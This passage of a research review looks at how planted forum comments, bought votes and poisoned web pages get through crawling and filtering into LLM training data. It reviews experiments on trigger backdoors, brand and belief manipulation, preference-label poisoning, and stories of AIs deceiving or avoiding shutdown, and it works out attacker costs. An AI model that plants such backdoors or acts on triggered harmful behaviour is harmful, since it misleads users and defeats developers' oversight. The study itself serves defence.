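Outside research, people have gotten posts to the top of large forums by buying votes. SiliconANGLE's *Move over, Facebook* (2016) reports that the journalists Phil Harper and Jay McGregor got two made-up stories onto Reddit's front page for less than $200. The Next Web (2017) describes a public relations company that bought upvotes for a link to a news article about its client's idea, and the post became the most popular on r/politics. More than 50 media outlets covered the story within days, and the company posted links to the new coverage and bought votes for those too.

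Neither case was a controlled test. The public relations company had also emailed more than 20,000 media contacts, and it had an interest in making its methods sound effective. The r/politics case is still relevant to training data because the coverage put the client's idea on dozens of news sites. A crawler could collect those pages without visiting Reddit, and filters based on Reddit scores would not apply to them.

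### Vote rings on other sites

A vote ring is a group of accounts that vote together to move chosen content up or down. The best measurements of this kind of voting come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code in projects called repositories. Users can star a repository to bookmark it or show approval, and people often use the number of stars to judge which software to trust.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched the public record of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred one repository and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within short periods. It found 6.0 million suspected fake stars, a little under 2% of the 326 million in the record, and 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns. The activity rose sharply in 2024.

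Some of the flagged users are probably innocent, since a real person can open an account, star one project and lose interest. The method caught 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts in a known malware campaign. Up to 90% of what it flagged had also disappeared from GitHub, a far higher rate than for repositories and accounts chosen at random. The researchers counted only repositories with at least 50 suspected fake stars, because sellers often don't offer fewer, so the six million figure leaves out manipulation on the scale of two or three votes.

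Most of the fake stars promoted malicious software that didn't stay online for long. One repository looked like a blockchain application but stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it, and at least 109 of its 111 stars were probably fake. Many of the other repositories concerned AI or blockchain. Fake stars helped to attract real ones for less than two months, and after that they became a liability. He and colleagues take this as evidence against buying stars to grow a project. The finding is less reassuring for anyone who selects training data by popularity, because a filter that counts stars would count the fake ones even if they attracted no real users.

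In 2014, the Thinkst team found a smaller ring on Disqus, a commenting service that many news sites use. Its 186 accounts posted 7,269 comments in four months, mainly on the sites of CNN, Al Jazeera and the Jerusalem Post, and voted for one another's comments to push them up. About a fifth of the comments were duplicates. The accounts took consistent positions on the Middle East while posing as Westerners, and the researchers could not tell who ran them.

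Both discoveries depended on public records of who had voted for what. Reddit, Stack Exchange and the technology forum Hacker News don't publish these records, so outsiders can't repeat the GitHub count there. Desai and colleagues concluded that similar rings were very likely operating on other sites, but they lacked the data to find them. The lack of a comparable figure for Stack Exchange or Hacker News therefore isn't evidence that votes there haven't been manipulated.

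### Which of the older results still hold?

Most of the Reddit evidence is at least eight years old, and reaching the top of the site now takes more than a few dozen votes. For *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), Chan, Choi and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts on r/popular every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023 and analysed a random sample of 10,000 posts. At a typical moment, a post on the feed had nearly 14,000 points and had received 396 votes in the previous ten minutes. Fifty accounts voting once each would have supplied about an eighth of those votes.

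Recent activity mattered more than the total score. A post with twice as many votes in the last ten minutes had 161% higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later, and one with twice as many comments had 92% higher odds. A post that was twice as old had 39% lower odds. A higher total score also went with lower odds of staying, which the researchers take to mean that their model leaves something out. They only observed the feed, so they can't say that votes kept posts there. But the pattern suggests that an early burst of votes would not keep a post on the front page for long unless real users kept voting and commenting.

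The effect of position seems to have lasted, since the 2025 experiment with r/popular screenshots found it on the redesigned site more than a decade after the random-vote studies. Earlier research cited in the same paper found that people voted on 73% of posts without reading the content, so a false claim in a well-placed post may get little scrutiny from voters. The evidence for herding on the visible score alone is older and comes mainly from one unnamed site.

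A campaign can use two fake votes to lift a comment over a low minimum score without relying on herding or the front page. Fake votes may be less likely to count now than in 2013 and 2014, when Glenski and Weninger checked their voting accounts from time to time and were confident that Reddit had counted every vote. Reddit now revokes inauthentic votes in bulk, so some of a campaign's votes would probably not last. That protects a training set only if Reddit revokes the votes before the dataset builder records the score. If Reddit revokes two fake votes a week after a builder has copied the comment with its score of 3, the comment drops back to 1 on the site but still passes the builder's filter.

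## How much planted text survives crawling and filtering?

Most of what a crawler collects is removed during curation, so even a comment that gets all the votes it needs may never reach a model. Graf and colleagues estimate the inclusion probability for comments on ordinary web pages at about 0.13%, or 13 in every 10,000 crawled pages. The main reason the figure is so low is that few pages have a comment section, so the chance is much higher for someone who posts only on pages that do.

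### The HalfLife formula

The method behind this estimate is called HalfLife. It splits the inclusion probability into three parts:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered).

P(injectable) is the chance that a page lets an outsider add text. P(captured) is the chance that text added to such a page remains after a crawler saves the page and a program extracts its plain text. P(not filtered) is the chance that the extracted page passes the filters. The second and third probabilities are calculated only over pages that got through the previous step.

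To estimate P(injectable), the researchers searched the code of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for signs of comment software. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages.

To estimate P(captured), the researchers worked on saved copies of web pages instead of posting on real websites. They replaced existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the extraction program that Olmo 3's developers used. The planted text survived in 71.9% of cases. They also posted a test comment on a private copy of WordPress, the most common comment software in their data, and it came through extraction intact.

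Comments tend to survive crawling because they are usually part of the page's code when the server sends it. Common Crawl saves a page before any scripts run, so it misses advertisements, which load through scripts. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots in the crawl and found no text advertisements. Comments that a forum loads through scripts would also be missing from the saved pages.

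The extracted pages then went through three filters from the Olmo 3 pipeline:

- A set of fixed rules removes pages from blocked sites, pages of unsuitable length, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition.
- A language filter keeps a page if a classifier gives it more than a 65% probability of being English and it contains at least two very common English words.
- A quality filter keeps pages that score above a minimum for their topic, using the classifier that learned partly from popular answers on r/explainlikeimfive.

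The table follows 10,000 crawled pages through the whole process.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 340 |
| Planted comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 244 |
| Page passes the fixed rules | 28.8% | 70 |
| Page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 28 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 13 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. (The paper's introduction gives an overall figure of 0.15%, but the measured parts multiply to 0.13%.)

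These losses are similar to those for web pages in general. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents for Olmo 3, and their fixed rules and language filter left 38.8 billion, or about 15%. Of the pages with planted comments, 12% passed the same two steps.

### Which figure applies to a campaign?

The 0.13% is an average over all crawled pages, including the 97% that have no comments. For someone who has just posted a comment, P(injectable) is 1, so the chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. If the page is also in English, the chance rises to roughly 10%, assuming that English pages pass the other filters at the average rate.

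Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is nearly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's training data. The comparison shows how much of the web is open to comments, but an attacker would need an enormous campaign to use all of it. *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Vaughan and Nagel, 2025) reports that the month's crawl contains 2.16 billion pages. If 3.4% of them have comments, an attacker would have to post on about 73 million pages to get planted text into the 2.8 million that make up 0.13% of the crawl.

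Deduplication made no difference in the HalfLife test, which used pages from a single crawl. It could matter more in a real pipeline such as Olmo 3's, which combined 104 crawls and often had several copies of the same page. When copies were nearly identical, Olmo 3's developers kept the most recent one. If Brennock's employee adds a short comment to an old blog post, the next crawl's copy may replace all the earlier clean ones. But if the blog's owner deletes the comment before the last crawl, the developers may keep a clean copy instead.

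### Why the wording of a comment hardly matters

Graf and colleagues found that the planted text had no significant effect on extraction or quality filtering. Of the pages with planted comments, 5.5% passed the filters, compared with 7.2% when they left the original comments in place.

The likely reason is that the filters assess each page as a whole, and a 37-word comment barely changes the language, length or quality score of an article with several hundred words. The filters would probably keep or discard a comment along with its page, regardless of the comment's own quality, so an advertisement for Brennock under a well-written article about commuting would likely get in.

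Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They had GPT-4.1 write comments that made false claims, smeared public figures or misstated a chatbot's identity. After each round, they told the model which comments had survived and had it try again. More rounds did not significantly increase survival.

One comment from this experiment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. Its page received a quality score about 300 times the minimum for its topic. That minimum was extremely low, so the score does not necessarily mean the page was good. None of the filters was designed to detect absurd claims.

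### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them, a step that the 0.13% figure does not include. One reason is that rewritten text can improve the trained model. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters scored 54.3% on tests of world knowledge after training on a mixture of original and rewritten text, compared with 51.3% after training on original text alone.

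Graf and colleagues tested how rewriting affects planted text that has already passed the filters. They split each page into short passages and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase them in the style of Wikipedia. They did this for four kinds of attack, using 257 to 310 pages for each.

| Purpose of the planted text | What the researchers looked for afterwards | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
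| Produce gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeat earlier instructions after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Give harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Favour one brand or product over another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting therefore seriously hinders a backdoor that depends on an exact string of characters. The harmful answers survived in 70% of pages, but usually without the trigger meant to activate them. A plain claim that Brennock makes the best lock doesn't depend on exact wording, and a good paraphrase should keep its meaning. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), which studies rewriting as a defence against poisoning, also finds that rewritten training examples keep the content a model needs to perform well.

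If a developer rewrote every page this way, the probability of including a claim like Brennock's would fall from 0.13% to a little under 0.09%. But rewriting is far from universal. Ettinger and colleagues tried five kinds of machine-written text from one large collection and dropped four because they worked worse than natural text.

The 65% figure may not apply to the Reddit quiz questions in Olmo 3. Turning a comment into a multiple-choice question changes it more than paraphrasing does, and a customer's opinion of a lock does not easily become a question with one correct answer.

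### Poisoned pages that people have really put online

The HalfLife comments never appeared on a public website, but *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies material that opponents of AI have deliberately served to crawlers. Some of it comes from a data-poisoning service, which generates text and code that look normal but contain errors. The rest comes from tarpits, programs that waste a crawler's time by leading it through an endless series of generated pages.

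The researchers collected 2,000 responses from the poisoning service in August 2026, and three of them checked a sample by hand. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the text documents. One program had two branches swapped, so it discarded a value when there was one to save. A sports report described a game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist.

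They then ran the code through the filtering pipeline used for StarCoder2, a language model for programming. The pipeline kept 93.6% of the poisoned code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the hand-checked documents that it kept, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering. The pipeline checked properties such as line length and duplication, and the poisoned code was normal in those respects. This result assumes that someone uploads the code to a public repository, since StarCoder2's developers collected code from public repositories and not from web pages.

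The results for text varied much more. The researchers rebuilt the pipelines for three datasets made from Common Crawl: FineWeb, DCLM and the older C4.

| Share of documents kept | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from the poisoning service | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Text from two tarpit programs | 0–6.7% | 3.6–3.8% | 0–2.0% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
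| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

FineWeb's and DCLM's filters removed most of the poisoned text, but they removed an even larger share of the genuine technical documentation that FineWeb's pipeline processed, which most of the poisoned text imitates. Nearly all the poisoned text they removed had failed a rule that most words in a document must contain a letter. Documentation full of symbols and numbers often breaks this rule, whether or not it contains errors.

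The poisoned text also passed the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than unfiltered web pages did, but this is partly because only 28% of the unfiltered pages were in English. Of the web pages that passed the language check, FineWeb's pipeline kept 33% and C4's kept 47%.

### From the open web into a released dataset

Zhang and colleagues also looked for output from these tools in Common Crawl. They checked eight public addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. Three of these had together supplied 564 different documents between January and June 2026, 550 from tarpits and 14 from the poisoning service. The tools' developers ran all three addresses themselves, so the count is weak evidence of how many other websites serve such material.

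One of these tarpits had already appeared in crawls from 2025 that were early enough to be in FineWeb. Common Crawl had saved 36 of the tarpit's pages in two of those crawls. The researchers searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from the same two crawls and found one of the 36 pages. That page was nonsense about baseball and Las Vegas, but FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence.

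A single page of nonsense is unlikely to change a model, but its survival is useful evidence about filtering. The rebuilt FineWeb pipeline kept 3% of the tarpit's archived pages, which predicts about one survivor out of 36, matching the single page that survived. This agreement gives some reason to trust survival rates measured on rebuilt pipelines, including the one in HalfLife.

### Filters check form

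Rules about symbols and repetition cannot detect a false statement. The poisoned text also did well with quality classifiers. DCLM's classifier, applied directly to the text, rated 42.6% of it good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. A classifier trained to recognise educational pages gave the poisoned text a slightly higher average score than the pages in FineWeb.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) helps to explain these scores. It finds that quality classifiers improve training mainly by removing bad pages, and that the pages they keep do not necessarily resemble the good examples. A classifier can also rely on features that have little to do with quality, such as the length of a text. Such classifiers are good enough to remove junk, which is what developers mostly need, but they can miss false text that is fluently written.

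Formatting had an especially clear effect on one tarpit page design. Zhang and colleagues filled it with generated text and changed one formatting feature at a time. A single change raised its survival rate under FineWeb's rules from 16.4% to 91.9% without altering the words.

They also tested three poisoned datasets from earlier research, comparing each with a clean version of the same documents. Poisoning changed the survival rate by no more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases the poisoned version survived more often. In one dataset, for example, the attack had replaced short refusals with longer, fluent answers, which were more likely to pass the filters.

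A page from a poisoning service is entirely planted, so it has to pass the filters on its own, whereas a forum comment can pass because of the article or thread around it. Either way, the pipeline does not check whether the planted claim is true, which would require outside evidence for a claim such as "Brennock locks are the hardest to cut".

### How far the estimate can be trusted

HalfLife uses a single pipeline. *FLUX* (2026) describes the pipelines for Common Crawl as broadly similar in design, but they differ in how much they remove. In Zhang and colleagues' test, between 0.2% and 15.3% of unfiltered pages survived. If pages with comments survived at the same rates, replacing HalfLife's 5.5% with those figures would change its inclusion probability from 0.13% to between about 0.005% and 0.37%. This calculation is rough because each pipeline also extracts text differently, but it suggests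 that HalfLife's estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more for another developer's model.

P(injectable) is uncertain as well. The HalfLife paper also reports a larger count of 372,883 pages with comment software in 100 of Common Crawl's archive files. An average file in that crawl holds about 21,600 pages, so this would be about 17% of pages, five times the 3.4% in the main estimate. The paper does not explain the difference. Only 23% of the pages in the larger count let people comment without an account.

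The researchers also could not measure how often attempts to post would succeed. Many websites have spam protection that is invisible in a saved page, and some owners approve each comment by hand. The test put planted text where real comments had already been accepted, so it assumed that every attempt would succeed. The true figure for an automated campaign is therefore probably lower, perhaps much lower.

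The biggest problem for forums is that the sample consists mainly of blogs. Of the pages with comment software, 85% had WordPress and less than 1% had phpBB or vBulletin, the two traditional forum programs in the count. A blog comment usually sits under a long article by someone else, but a forum thread may consist entirely of comments, so planted text could make up much more of the page and have more influence on whether the page passes filtering.

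Reddit began disallowing all crawlers in its robots.txt file in June 2024 (Willison, 2024), so its content is probably almost absent from recent crawls. Most of the HalfLife numbers would change for developers who license Reddit's content instead of crawling it.

### What would change with a licensed Reddit feed?

On Reddit, P(injectable) would rise sharply, because nearly every thread exists to collect comments. The 3.4% would no longer apply, and a planted comment's survival would depend on whether Reddit's software or the subreddit's moderators removed it. HalfLife has no term for such removals, and their rate would have to be measured on Reddit.

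If the developer received the text through a licensed feed instead of extracting it from web pages, P(captured) would probably rise from 71.9% to nearly 100%. The feed would still miss anything the licence excluded or that was deleted before delivery. If it also reported later deletions, the developer could remove those comments before training began.

P(not filtered) could rise or fall. A planted comment could still benefit from the text around it if the developer kept whole threads together. If the developer filtered each comment separately, as in Dolma, the comment would have to pass the filter by itself. The planted texts in the HalfLife test were a little over 200 characters long, so all but the longest would have failed Dolma's 500-character minimum. Rewording might also start to help, since the filter's result would no longer depend mainly on somebody else's article.

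Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of Brennock's comments stay up, the feed delivers all of those, and a fifth pass the developer's filters. The inclusion probability would be 0.5 × 1 × 0.2, or 10%. The fair comparison is with the 4% for a blog comment that has already been posted, not the 0.13% for a random web page. The licensed route would then be two or three times as good for the attacker as blog comments, but a strict filter could easily make it worse than them.

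If the feed included scores and the developer set a minimum score, fake upvotes could also raise P(not filtered). Repeated rewording did not raise it in the HalfLife test.

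## How much planted text does it take to change a model?

Researchers have measured planted text in two ways, which give very different amounts for a large training set. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents, or 420,000 tokens, could plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. Experiments on belief manipulation have instead set a token poison rate, the share of all training tokens that comes from planted text, usually between 0.001% and 0.1%. In Olmo 3's training set of 5.9 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 59 million tokens, or 140 times as much text as the 250 documents. At about 160 tokens each, some 2,600 comments like Brennock's would match the 250 documents, and about 370,000 would make up 0.001% of Olmo 3's data. Both numbers include only text that reaches the training set, so a campaign with a low inclusion probability would have to post far more.

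### The 250-document backdoor

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (another name for weights). Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common guideline for training the best model with a fixed amount of computing. The others received half or twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

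The researchers measured the result by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the writing had noticeably broken down. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter one.

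Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by the extra clean text.

In a second experiment, the researchers taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They found the same pattern in post-training. When they trained Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, to answer harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the effect of a given number of poisoned ones.

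The German backdoor weakened slowly when training continued on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The speed varied with how the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data. With only three mixtures to compare, they could not explain the differences. Clean training might eventually remove such a backdoor, but this experiment does not show how much would be needed.

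The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, about ten times the length of the Brennock comment, so the 250-document result doesn't show that 250 short comments would work. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors planted in pretraining would survive post-training, and they warn that more complicated behaviours may need more examples.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since tested both points in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor, which made an agent take a harmful action when the trigger appeared, survived post-training and worked more often in larger models. With one kind of trigger, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens made the largest model take the harmful action at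 least once in 32 attempts on 20% of test prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, the figure was 1.4% in a single training run. That was ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment, but the effect was much weaker, which suggests that no single number applies to all backdoors.

### Measuring belief manipulation by share

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) began the practice of setting a poison rate for pretraining experiments in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, replacing up to 0.1% of the text with planted text. They tested three backdoors and also tried to change the models' answers to 50 comparisons between products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether the Nile is longer than the Yangtze. For each comparison,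 they wrote 40 questions for training and kept ten others for testing. The planted text consisted of chats in which an assistant always favoured the chosen side.

After post-training, the poisoned models still favoured the chosen side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The gibberish backdoor also survived, but one meant to make models answer harmful requests did not. Zhang and his co-authors tested belief manipulation only at 0.1%, so their results don't show how little text would have been enough. If all 100 comparisons shared one training run, as seems likely from the number of models they trained, each comparison had about a million planted tokens.

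They did test the gibberish backdoor at lower rates. It clearly persisted at 0.001% of their training set, or a million tokens, but the next rate down, 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens, had no clear effect. Souly and colleagues found a threshold between 100 and 250 documents, or roughly 170,000 to 420,000 tokens, which falls within the same range. The two results for the gibberish backdoor are therefore consistent, although one is given as a share of the training data and the other as a number of documents.

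### Citroen or Renault?

Graf and colleagues tested belief manipulation at lower rates and with text more like real comments. They used three pairs of names: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions and answers favouring one name, planted 40 in the training data, and kept 20 for testing. The score is how often the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to an otherwise identical answer favouring the other name.

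The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. They then went through instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses examples of good answers, with no planted text in it. The table shows how many percentage points the score rose above that of a clean model of the same size, and how many planted tokens each poison rate represents.

| Planted tokens | Parameters | Poison rate | Rise before tuning | Rise after tuning |
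|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the number of planted tokens predicted the shift better than the poison rate. At a poison rate of 0.001%, the shift ranged from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. But 260,000 planted tokens in a 65-million-parameter model and 284,000 in a 709-million-parameter model had similar effects, although the poison rates differed by a factor of ten. The same was true of the two models with just under three million planted tokens. The results for belief manipulation therefore look much like those for backdoors,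 even though the researchers reported the amount of planted text as a share of the training data. Adding more planted text eventually stopped increasing the shift, and no model scored above 74%.

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models. With 0.1% planted text, the smallest model kept 40% of its shift after tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the rise after tuning was 2.3 points, and a hundred times as much planted text increased it only to 2.6. With only three pairs of names, differences of two or three points could easily be chance.

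The planted text in the table was labelled as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which few forum posts are. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels and planted the plain questions and answers at 0.1%, the largest model's score rose by 18.2 points before tuning. After tuning, it was 0.3 points below the clean model's. This is probably the closest laboratory result to a forum campaign against a chatbot, and it suggests such a campaign would fail. However, the smallest model kept a 9.0-point shift from the unlabelled text.

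Zhang and his co-authors found a more lasting effect in models up to five times as large. They used chat-formatted text with thousands of different questions, whereas Graf and colleagues repeated the same 40 texts. Even at the lowest rate, each of those 40 must have appeared a few hundred times in the largest model's training data. Greater variety might help a preference survive tuning, but the two experiments also used different training data and post-training, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

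### Why competing text matters

A simple calculation helps to explain when a fixed number of texts might be enough. Suppose that p planted texts support a claim and c other texts contradict it, and that the model's preference follows what it has read. The claim's share of the relevant text is

p / (p + c).

For a trigger phrase that nobody else uses, c is zero, so planted text is 100% of the relevant text from the first document. The attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the pattern. Adding unrelated text to the training set does not change any value in the formula.

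For a claim that other people dispute, the attacker also has to outweigh the c competing texts. If 900 texts say that a rival's lock is better than Brennock's, the attacker needs 900 planted texts to match them and 2,700 to make up 75% of the texts on the question. On a widely discussed subject, a training set ten times as large would probably contain ten times as many competing texts, so the attacker would need ten times as many planted texts. In that case, a share of all tokens is a more sensible measure than a fixed number of texts.

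Without planted text, the models in Graf and colleagues' experiment scored between 51% and 57%, so they had no strong preference between Citroen and Renault or in the other pairs. This may be why the number of planted tokens predicted the results so well. It also means the experiment doesn't show how much planted text it would take to reverse a strong preference.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested that more directly. They took trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and continued training them on text about 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France. Some of the text gave the correct answer and the rest gave a plausible false one. When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% it was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it was over 55%. An even split thus left the models well short of choosing the false answer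 half the time, perhaps because they had learned the correct one in their original training. (About 25–35% of answers matched neither version.)

The extra training contained only text about these facts. In an ordinary training run, the false statements would be spread among other material, which might weaken their effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the balance of statements matters than of how many statements an attacker would need.

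Evidence from existing training sets is consistent with this. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) estimated how many documents supported or rejected 12 disputed medical claims. In Dolma, about 46,000 documents supported a link between vaccines and autism, but they were only 31% of the documents that took a side. About 330 supported magnet therapy for arthritis, but they were 66% of those that took a side. A model's chance of repeating a claim was more closely related to the percentage of supporting documents than to their number. None of the three models with public training data rejected the claim about magnets. This is a correlation across 12 claims, so other differences between the claims could explain some of it.

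Some kinds of text may also influence a model more than others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found that when training texts conflict, models learn more readily from formal writing with few spelling mistakes, especially if the models are large. A casual forum post would therefore have less influence than a magazine review that contradicted it. The researchers think models favour these features because text that has them usually agrees with the rest of the training data.

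Consistency can also make a false claim easier for a model to learn. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) suggests that models have difficulty learning random errors, because nothing in the question predicts them, but learn a coherent set of false statements much more easily. An attacker can make a hundred planted comments repeat the same mistake about a lock, whereas cyclists' honest mistakes will vary.

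A small share of poisoned text can affect a model's answers even on a subject with plenty of competing text. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* describes a simulated attack on The Pile, a public training set, in which misinformation replaced 0.001% of the tokens. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to make medical errors. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* puts the increase in harmful answers at 4.8%.

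### Are obscure subjects easier?

If competing text is the main obstacle, an attacker should do best on a subject that few people write about. In the magnet therapy example, Jia and colleagues estimate that roughly 170 documents in Dolma rejected the claim, against about 100,000 that rejected a link between vaccines and autism. Raising the share of documents that support the vaccine link to the same 66% would take about 150,000 more supporting documents. Graf and colleagues make a similar point about languages with little text online, where planted material could more easily become a large part of the training data.

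None of these experiments tests the idea properly. A good test would plant the same text about many subjects and vary only the amount of honest writing about each. In the closest result, from Churina and colleagues, specialised facts and facts tied to a particular time shifted less than common, concrete ones, which seems to go against the prediction. But the researchers gave each fact the same mixture of true and false statements, so true statements in the new training text were no scarcer for obscure facts than for famous ones. Their result may show that some facts are harder to change for other reasons.

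The amount of text that planted comments must compete with also depends on the user's question. Brennock is a little-known company, so planted comments might supply nearly all the text that answers "Are Brennock locks any good?" If a user asks for the best bicycle lock, the comments would compete with everything people have written about every other brand. A campaign for an obscure product may therefore work best on people who have already heard of it.

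### Poisoned preference data

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, so a small amount of poison can make up a larger share of it. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) poisoned Stanford's SHP, the set of Reddit comment pairs labelled by votes. They added 3,500 pairs to its 349,000 training pairs, or 1%. In most of the new pairs, the answer labelled as better mentioned a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, positively or negatively. A language model wrote these answers to resemble the highest-rated replies. The researchers also added 2,000 pairs, or 4.6%, to HH-RLHF, a smaller set of labelled chatbot answers.

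The researchers trained a reward model on each poisoned set. An 11-billion-parameter language model then wrote 32 answers to each question, the reward model picked the best, and the researchers trained the language model on the chosen answers. They repeated this three times. They counted an attack as successful if the share of answers mentioning the subject in the intended way kept rising and reached at least 10%.

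By that standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. In 10 of the 12 attacks meant to produce positive mentions, at least 95% of the final answers praised the subject, even when the question had nothing to do with it. A developer would almost certainly notice a chatbot that brought Coca-Cola into every conversation. Negative opinions were harder to plant, and in five cases they appeared in no more than 3% of answers.

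The attack was a little harder than the 1% figure suggests. The researchers also put the planted answers into the language model's fine-tuning data, where they made up 5.1% of the SHP examples. When a clean reward model chose among the poisoned language model's answers, it picked few with planted content unless most of them already had it. The quality of the planted answers' writing also helped the attack. A reward model trained on clean SHP data preferred them to the top Reddit replies 65% of the time, and poisoning raised this to 90%.

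A forum campaign couldn't add pairs directly to SHP, because each comment's label would depend on votes. One winning comment can appear in up to 49 pairs, so a little over 70 comments could in theory produce 3,500 pairs, but these would have much less variety than the thousands of planted answers in the experiment.

Fake votes can also reverse the label on a pair that would have been in the dataset anyway, which Baumgärtner and colleagues didn't test. Let P be the reward model's current estimate of the probability that the first of two answers is better. Training on a label that favors the first answer raises its reward relative to the second's in proportion to 1 − P. The opposite label lowers it in proportion to P. Reversing a label therefore changes the training update by the same amount whatever the value of P, since (1 − P) + P = 1. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*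 (2026) proves a related result for training a simplified language model directly on preference pairs.

Suppose a dataset contains n labels for what is essentially the same comparison, and a campaign reverses k of them. The pushes in the two directions balance when

(n − k)(1 − P) = kP, which gives P = (n − k) / n.

If the first answer was better in every original label and the campaign reverses a quarter of them, P settles at 0.75 and the reward model still scores that answer higher. The campaign has to reverse more than half the labels to make the other answer score higher. On a narrow subject, that may be a tiny part of the dataset. If SHP had 20 comparisons involving Brennock locks, reversing 11 labels, about 0.003% of its 385,000 pairs, would be enough in this idealised case. A real reward model also learns from similar comparisons elsewhere, which could help or hinder the campaign.

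Research on reversed labels doesn't yet provide a measured share to check this against. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes reversing all or some of the labels on one chosen topic. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds new pairs may need a large number of them, and a newer method that reverses a small, carefully selected set of labels. Selecting those labels requires knowledge of the dataset, which a forum voter doesn't have. The 1% of added pairs in *Best-of-Venom* is still the most relevant measurement, but it can't replace a test of reversed votes.

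### Text about AI systems

Experiments on brands and facts measure fairly narrow preferences. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether text about AI could change a model's behavior more generally. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with machine-written stories and articles about AI systems making up about 1% of the training data. One model was given text in which the AI systems behaved well in difficult situations, and another was given text in which they deceived people, sought power or avoided being shut down.

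The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them harmful or deceptive. A model trained without the added stories chose the bad action 45% of the time. Negative stories raised this to 51%, and positive ones reduced it to 9%. Removing most of the existing discussion of AI from the training data, without adding anything, reduced the rate from 45% to 31%. The added stories dealt with situations like those in the test. In other situations, the positive stories still reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, but the negative stories made no difference.

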